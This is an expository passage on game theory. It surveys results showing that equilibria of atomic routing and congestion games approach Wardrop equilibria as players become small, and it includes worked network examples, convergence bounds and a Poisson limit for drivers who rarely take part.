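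The proof first shows that the randomness disappears. The load on a link is the sum of the players' sizes, each counted if that player uses the link. The players randomise independently, so the variance of the load is the sum of their separate variances. A player of size wᵢ who uses the link with probability s contributes wᵢ²s(1 − s), which is at most wᵢ²/4. The whole variance is therefore at most

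¼ × (the sum of the squared sizes) ≤ ¼ × (the largest size) × (the total traffic),

which goes to zero. With one unit of traffic and a hundred equal players, the standard deviation of any load is at most 0.05, and with ten thousand players it is at most 0.005.

Suppose route r carries traffic in the limit. In every late enough game, some player uses r with positive probability, so r's expected cost to that player is no higher than that of any alternative s. These costs depend partly on the player's own load, which is at most the largest player size and so shrinks to zero. The loads are bounded and converge to fixed values, and the costs are continuous, so the expected costs converge to the costs at those values. Therefore r costs no more than s at the limiting loads, which is Wardrop's condition.

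This argument uses neither a potential for the finite games nor convexity. Convexity matters only for whether the fluid game has one set of equilibrium loads or many.

With two identical roads, many equilibria can merge at once. Cominetti and colleagues describe many equilibria between the one in which everyone tosses a coin and the pure ones. In these, some drivers always go north, some always go south, and the rest randomise so that both roads have the same expected cost. All of them approach an even split of the traffic as the drivers become small.

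### Explicit rates and where they break down

For equilibria that may be mixed, Cominetti and colleagues also give a bound on the distance. It requires the slopes of the costs to lie between m and M, as before, and to change at a limited rate, at most Λ per unit of load. The root-mean-square difference between a link's random load and its Wardrop load is then at most θ√w, where w is the size of the largest player and

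θ = √(D/4) + √(KD(2M + ΛD/4)/m).

The first term comes from the variance. The second comes from the expected loads, which form a Wardrop equilibrium up to an error proportional to w. If the total traffic also differs between the finite and fluid games, the bound gains a term proportional to the square root of the difference.

In the three-node network with a = 1 and b = 7, θ is about 8.2, so the bound is 0.26 with a thousand connections per origin. This is much larger than the pure equilibria's distance of 0.006, but the bound also covers every mixed equilibrium. For mixed equilibria, no bound can shrink faster than √w, because when drivers choose between two identical roads by tossing coins, the standard deviation of the load on each road is exactly √(Dw)/2, the first term of the bound.

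The constant θ grows without limit as the smallest slope m approaches zero, and an example by Cominetti and colleagues shows that this reflects a real difficulty. Two groups of drivers travel from different origins to the same destination. Each group can take its own outer road, or its own access road to a central road that both groups share. The central road's cost equals its load, while each outer or access road costs only β times its load.

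For example, with β = 0.01, 2,650 drivers in the first group and 2,703 in the second, the Wardrop equilibrium has no traffic from the first group on the central road and the equivalent of 26.5 drivers from the second. If drivers are indivisible, any combination of 26 drivers on that road is an equilibrium as long as at least one is from the second group. The first group can therefore have up to 25 drivers there, compared with none in the Wardrop equilibrium. With a smaller β, this gap grows to hundreds or thousands of drivers.

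The total load on the central road hardly differs, at 26 or 26.5 drivers. The equilibria differ in which drivers use it, because trading a few drivers between the groups barely changes the costs of the roads whose costs are nearly flat. The construction needs more drivers as β falls, so the discrepancy becomes a smaller share of all traffic. In this example, a forecast of the flow on each road would be off by at most half a per cent of the total traffic.

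### What happens to total cost

When the three assumptions hold, the total cost at equilibrium also converges to that of the Wardrop equilibrium, and the lowest possible total cost converges to the lowest possible in the non-atomic game. Cominetti and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy and the price of stability approach the same number. The worst losses possible in atomic games therefore cannot occur when players are small.

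In the AAE example, four players can reach an equilibrium with 2.5 times the lowest total cost because each is indifferent between a detour and a direct link. This equilibrium disappears if two half-size players make each of the four trips instead. A player going from u to v through w would still have a cost of 3, but switching to the direct link would now reduce it to 2.5, whereas a full-size player's cost would stay at 3. Checking the other combinations shows that direct travel is the only pure equilibrium, and this remains true with any larger number of players per trip. The number of pure equilibria therefore falls from two to one.

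In the Wheatstone network, where a free link between two routes creates a zigzag route, several equilibria persist, as they do in the three-node network. Let n drivers, each with 1/n of a unit of traffic, travel from S to T. In the non-atomic game, all traffic takes the zigzag. In the atomic game, a driver on the upper route pays 1 instead of using the lower route's second link, whose cost is its load. If u drivers take the upper route, that link would cost 1 − (u − 1)/n to one of them who switched to the zigzag, so switching helps exactly when u is at least 2. By symmetry, a pure equilibrium has at most one driver on each of the two outer routes. This leaves four sets of equilibrium loads for every n, the same four patterns as with two drivers. They merge as n grows because each driver is only 1/n of the traffic.

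If everyone takes the zigzag, the total cost is 4/3 of the lowest possible for every even n. If one driver takes each outer route, the ratio is

(4n² − 4n + 4)/(3n²),

which is 1 for two drivers, 1.21 for ten and 1.32 for a hundred. The best equilibrium gets worse as the players shrink, since the own-load effect that kept some drivers off the zigzag fades. Cominetti and colleagues overlook this equilibrium for three or more players and list only those in which at most one player leaves the zigzag, so their price of stability is slightly too high, but it has the same limit of 4/3.

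### Players who value the roads differently

The results so far assume that everyone on a link has the same cost. Milchtaich (2000), in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, lets costs differ between players, but each player chooses only one resource, as on parallel links. A player's payoff falls as more players choose the same resource.

Such games can have many equilibria. If there are as many players as resources, and every player dislikes sharing strongly enough, any assignment of one player to each resource is an equilibrium. Two players might both prefer to swap, but whichever moved first would have to share a resource.

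Milchtaich makes the players small by replacing each of the n original players with identical copies whose weights add up to that player's weight, and records what share of each player's copies chooses each resource. As the number of copies grows, the set of equilibria shrinks to a single point in almost every such game. In the limiting game, the total weight on each resource and each player's payoff are the same in every equilibrium, and so is who chooses which resource, except in special cases.

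Two identical drivers choosing between two identical roads are a special case in which the equilibrium loads agree but the two groups' choices do not get closer. For any number of copies, there is one equilibrium where all of the first driver's copies go north and all of the second's go south, and another where they do the reverse. This requires both groups to be indifferent between the same two roads, so that they can trade places without changing the loads. A small change in one group's preferences usually removes this coincidence. In general, if we draw a line between each group and every resource that is optimal for it, the lines almost never form a closed loop.

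Milchtaich applies the result to ecology, with animal species as the groups and habitats as the resources. If each species has many members that compete for food, the number of species that spread over more than one habitat is generally smaller than the number of habitats.

### Splitting players who become small

When players can split their traffic, the finite game often has only one equilibrium, but that equilibrium may not be near the Wardrop equilibrium. Haurie and Marcotte studied this case first, in 1985. They replaced each player with more and more identical players who shared the original player's traffic, and proved that the equilibria converge to the Wardrop equilibrium.

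Altman, Combes and colleagues, in *Routing Games in the many players regime*, show how a potential emerges in the process. If n identical players replace one splitting player, all n divide their traffic in the same way at equilibrium. We can therefore treat them as one player who controls the group's traffic but has a different cost. On each link, this cost is

(1/n) × (the group's load × the link's cost) + ((n − 1)/n) × (the area under the link's cost curve).

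With n = 1, only the first part remains, which is the ordinary cost of a splitting player. As n grows, the second part dominates. This part is the same for every group, and its sum over the links is the fluid potential. Splitting players with curved costs usually have no shared potential, but they nearly share one when each is small. Haurie and Marcotte's proof relied on Rosen's slope condition, which can fail even on two parallel links with queueing delays. Altman and colleagues avoid the condition, so their result covers such delays.

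We can follow the convergence in the three-node network by replacing the controller at each origin with n controllers who each route 1/n of its traffic. Setting each one's marginal costs on the two routes equal gives the share of traffic on the detour at the only equilibrium:

x = b/((2n + 1)a + 2b).

With n = 1, this is the earlier b/(3a + 2b). The table compares it with the equilibria of n indivisible connections per origin, again for a = 1 and b = 7:

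| Players per origin | Detour share with splitting players | Detour shares with indivisible players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0 or 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.0326 | 0, 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.00347 | 0, 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 |

For large n, the splitting players' share is close to b/(2an), which is also the upper limit on the share for indivisible players. For both kinds of player, the effect of a player's own load shrinks like 1/n. This effect shifts the splitting players' single equilibrium away from the Wardrop equilibrium, while for indivisible players it spreads several equilibria apart.

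*Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (Jacquot and Wan, 2018) gives a convergence rate for players who can split their traffic, possibly with different limits on how they divide it. The links can also be time slots over which households spread their use of electricity. If the costs are convex and their slopes stay between two positive numbers, the squared distance between the equilibrium loads and the Wardrop loads is at most a constant times the size of the largest player, divided by the smallest slope. The bound has a further term for any mismatch between the players' limits and those of the fluid they approximate. It holds for any equilibrium of each finite game, so the equilibria need not be unique. If each player also has a strong preference for a particular way of dividing the traffic, the individual choices converge as well as the totals.

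### From the fluid back to the finite game

A planner may also want to use the fluid model to predict the equilibrium of a large finite game. In *Efficient Estimation of Equilibria of Large Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Players*, Wan, Jacquot and colleagues (2018) sort many splitting players into a few groups with similar characteristics, replace each group with a fluid and compute the Wardrop equilibrium. Their bound on the error depends on how much the players in a group differ and how large each player is. In an example about charging electric vehicles, this method was six times as fast as computing the original equilibrium, with a relative error below 2 per cent.

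Players could also use the fluid equilibrium to guide their own behaviour. *The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2024) gives an example in which guests at a holiday village choose between the hotel, worth 0 to everyone, and the beach, worth ½ minus the share of guests who go there. With a continuum of guests, half go to the beach and everyone is indifferent. Indifference doesn't determine which guests go, so in a village with n guests each could toss a coin. A guest who goes to the beach then expects −1/(2n), because that guest adds to the crowd. Staying at the hotel for certain would raise a guest's expected payoff by only 1/(4n), so tossing a coin is nearly optimal when n is large.

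Chen and colleagues prove that this method works in general if players with similar preferences use similar strategies in the continuum game. With probability approaching one, the outcome after everyone has randomized is also nearly an equilibrium, so few players would regret their choice by much. Without that continuity condition, the method can fail. The result concerns approximate equilibria, and some equilibria of the continuum game may have no exact equilibrium near them.

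### When the equilibria stay apart

If some player keeps a fixed share of the traffic, the own-load effect does not vanish. Suppose that at each origin of the three-node network, one indivisible player has a fifth of the traffic and the rest is fluid. With a = 1 and b = 7, nobody taking the detour is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for only the two large players to take it, each using the other's direct link. The crossing link then costs 0.4 and each direct link costs 7, so the detour costs 7.4. A large player who returned alone to its own direct link would raise the load there to 1.2 and the cost to 8.4. The crossing link carries 0.4 units at one equilibrium and none at the other, however finely the rest of the traffic is divided.

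With one large splitting player, there may still be a single equilibrium, but it can differ from the Wardrop equilibrium. In the earlier example with two roads and ten units of traffic, the Wardrop equilibrium puts everything on road 1. Suppose instead that one splitting player controls five units and the other five are fluid. The fluid all takes road 1. The large player sends only 2.5 units there, because its marginal cost is then 7.5 + 2.5 = 10, the same as on road 2. Road 1 therefore carries 7.5 units rather than ten. Cominetti and colleagues conjecture that when a few companies keep substantial shares and everyone else becomes small, the games converge to this kind of mixture of large players and fluid traffic.

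For the equilibria to approach the Wardrop equilibrium, the decision-makers must become small, not just the units of traffic. Altman and Touati show that with one controller at each origin, increasing the number of connections per controller leads instead to the equilibrium with divisible traffic. In that equilibrium, 7/17 of the connections take the detour if a = 1 and b = 7. Harks's bound for packets is also on the distance to an equilibrium with divisible traffic.

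Journey times that stay constant over a range of loads can also prevent equilibria from merging, even if every player becomes small. On the two parallel roads that take ten minutes with up to six units of traffic, ten drivers of one unit each have three sets of equilibrium loads, a hundred drivers of a tenth of a unit have 21, and a thousand drivers of a hundredth have 201. As the drivers become smaller, the loads fill the range from four to six units more densely and do not converge. The theorem for small players still holds, because every point in this range is a Wardrop equilibrium. The journey time is ten minutes at all of them, so the drivers' journey times converge although the loads do not.

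### Drivers who are rarely on the road

Players can also become less important by taking part less often. Suppose that each of n drivers has a full unit of load but is on the road with probability only d/n, independently of the others. The expected number of drivers on the road is d for every n, but the actual number stays random as n grows, and its distribution approaches a Poisson distribution with mean d. With small players, the variance of the load vanished because each contributed so little. Here it remains, because each driver who turns up contributes a whole unit.

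Cominetti and colleagues prove that the equilibrium loads of such games approach Poisson distributions whose means solve a fluid problem with modified costs. If a link has an expected load x, its modified cost is

the expected value of c(1 + X), where X has a Poisson distribution with mean x.

The 1 stands for the driver's own load, which does not disappear in the limit. The theorem allows drivers to have different probabilities of taking part, as long as the largest probability shrinks to zero and the expected traffic between each origin and destination approaches a fixed value. The costs must also not grow too fast, so any polynomial is acceptable but the factorial of the load is not.

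Averaging over the random load can restore uniqueness. On the two roads that take ten minutes with up to six units, suppose drivers of one unit each turn up at random, ten on average. There is always some chance that more than six end up on the same road, so the modified cost strictly rises with the expected load. The limit then has a single equilibrium, with an average of five drivers on each road and an expected journey of about 10.9 minutes. Cominetti and colleagues show that the limit has a single equilibrium whenever each link's cost never falls with load and is not constant.

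The modified costs can also change which routes drivers take. On the Wheatstone network with an average of one driver present, a driver on the zigzag expects a cost of at least 1 on each of its two congestible links from their own load alone. An outer route replaces one of these links with a link that always costs 1. In the limit, nobody takes the zigzag, half the traffic takes each outer route, and the total cost is the lowest possible. With small players who are always present, everyone takes the zigzag and the ratio is 4/3.

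Randomness can make the equilibrium less efficient. Suppose that one unit of traffic chooses between two roads, one whose cost equals its load and another whose cost is always 2. If the traffic is a fluid, all of it takes the first road at a cost of 1, which is optimal. With rare drivers, the first road's modified cost is 1 + x, where x is its expected load, so everyone still takes it and has an expected cost of 2. Splitting the traffic evenly would reduce the expected total cost from 2 to 1.75, so the price of anarchy is 8/7.

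To check whether such fluctuations occur on real roads, Cominetti and colleagues plot traffic counts from a Dublin road for three ten-minute intervals between 7:00 and 7:30 a.m. on every Thursday in 2017 and 2018. Their week-to-week variation resembles a Poisson distribution with the same mean, whereas a Wardrop equilibrium would predict a single number for each interval.
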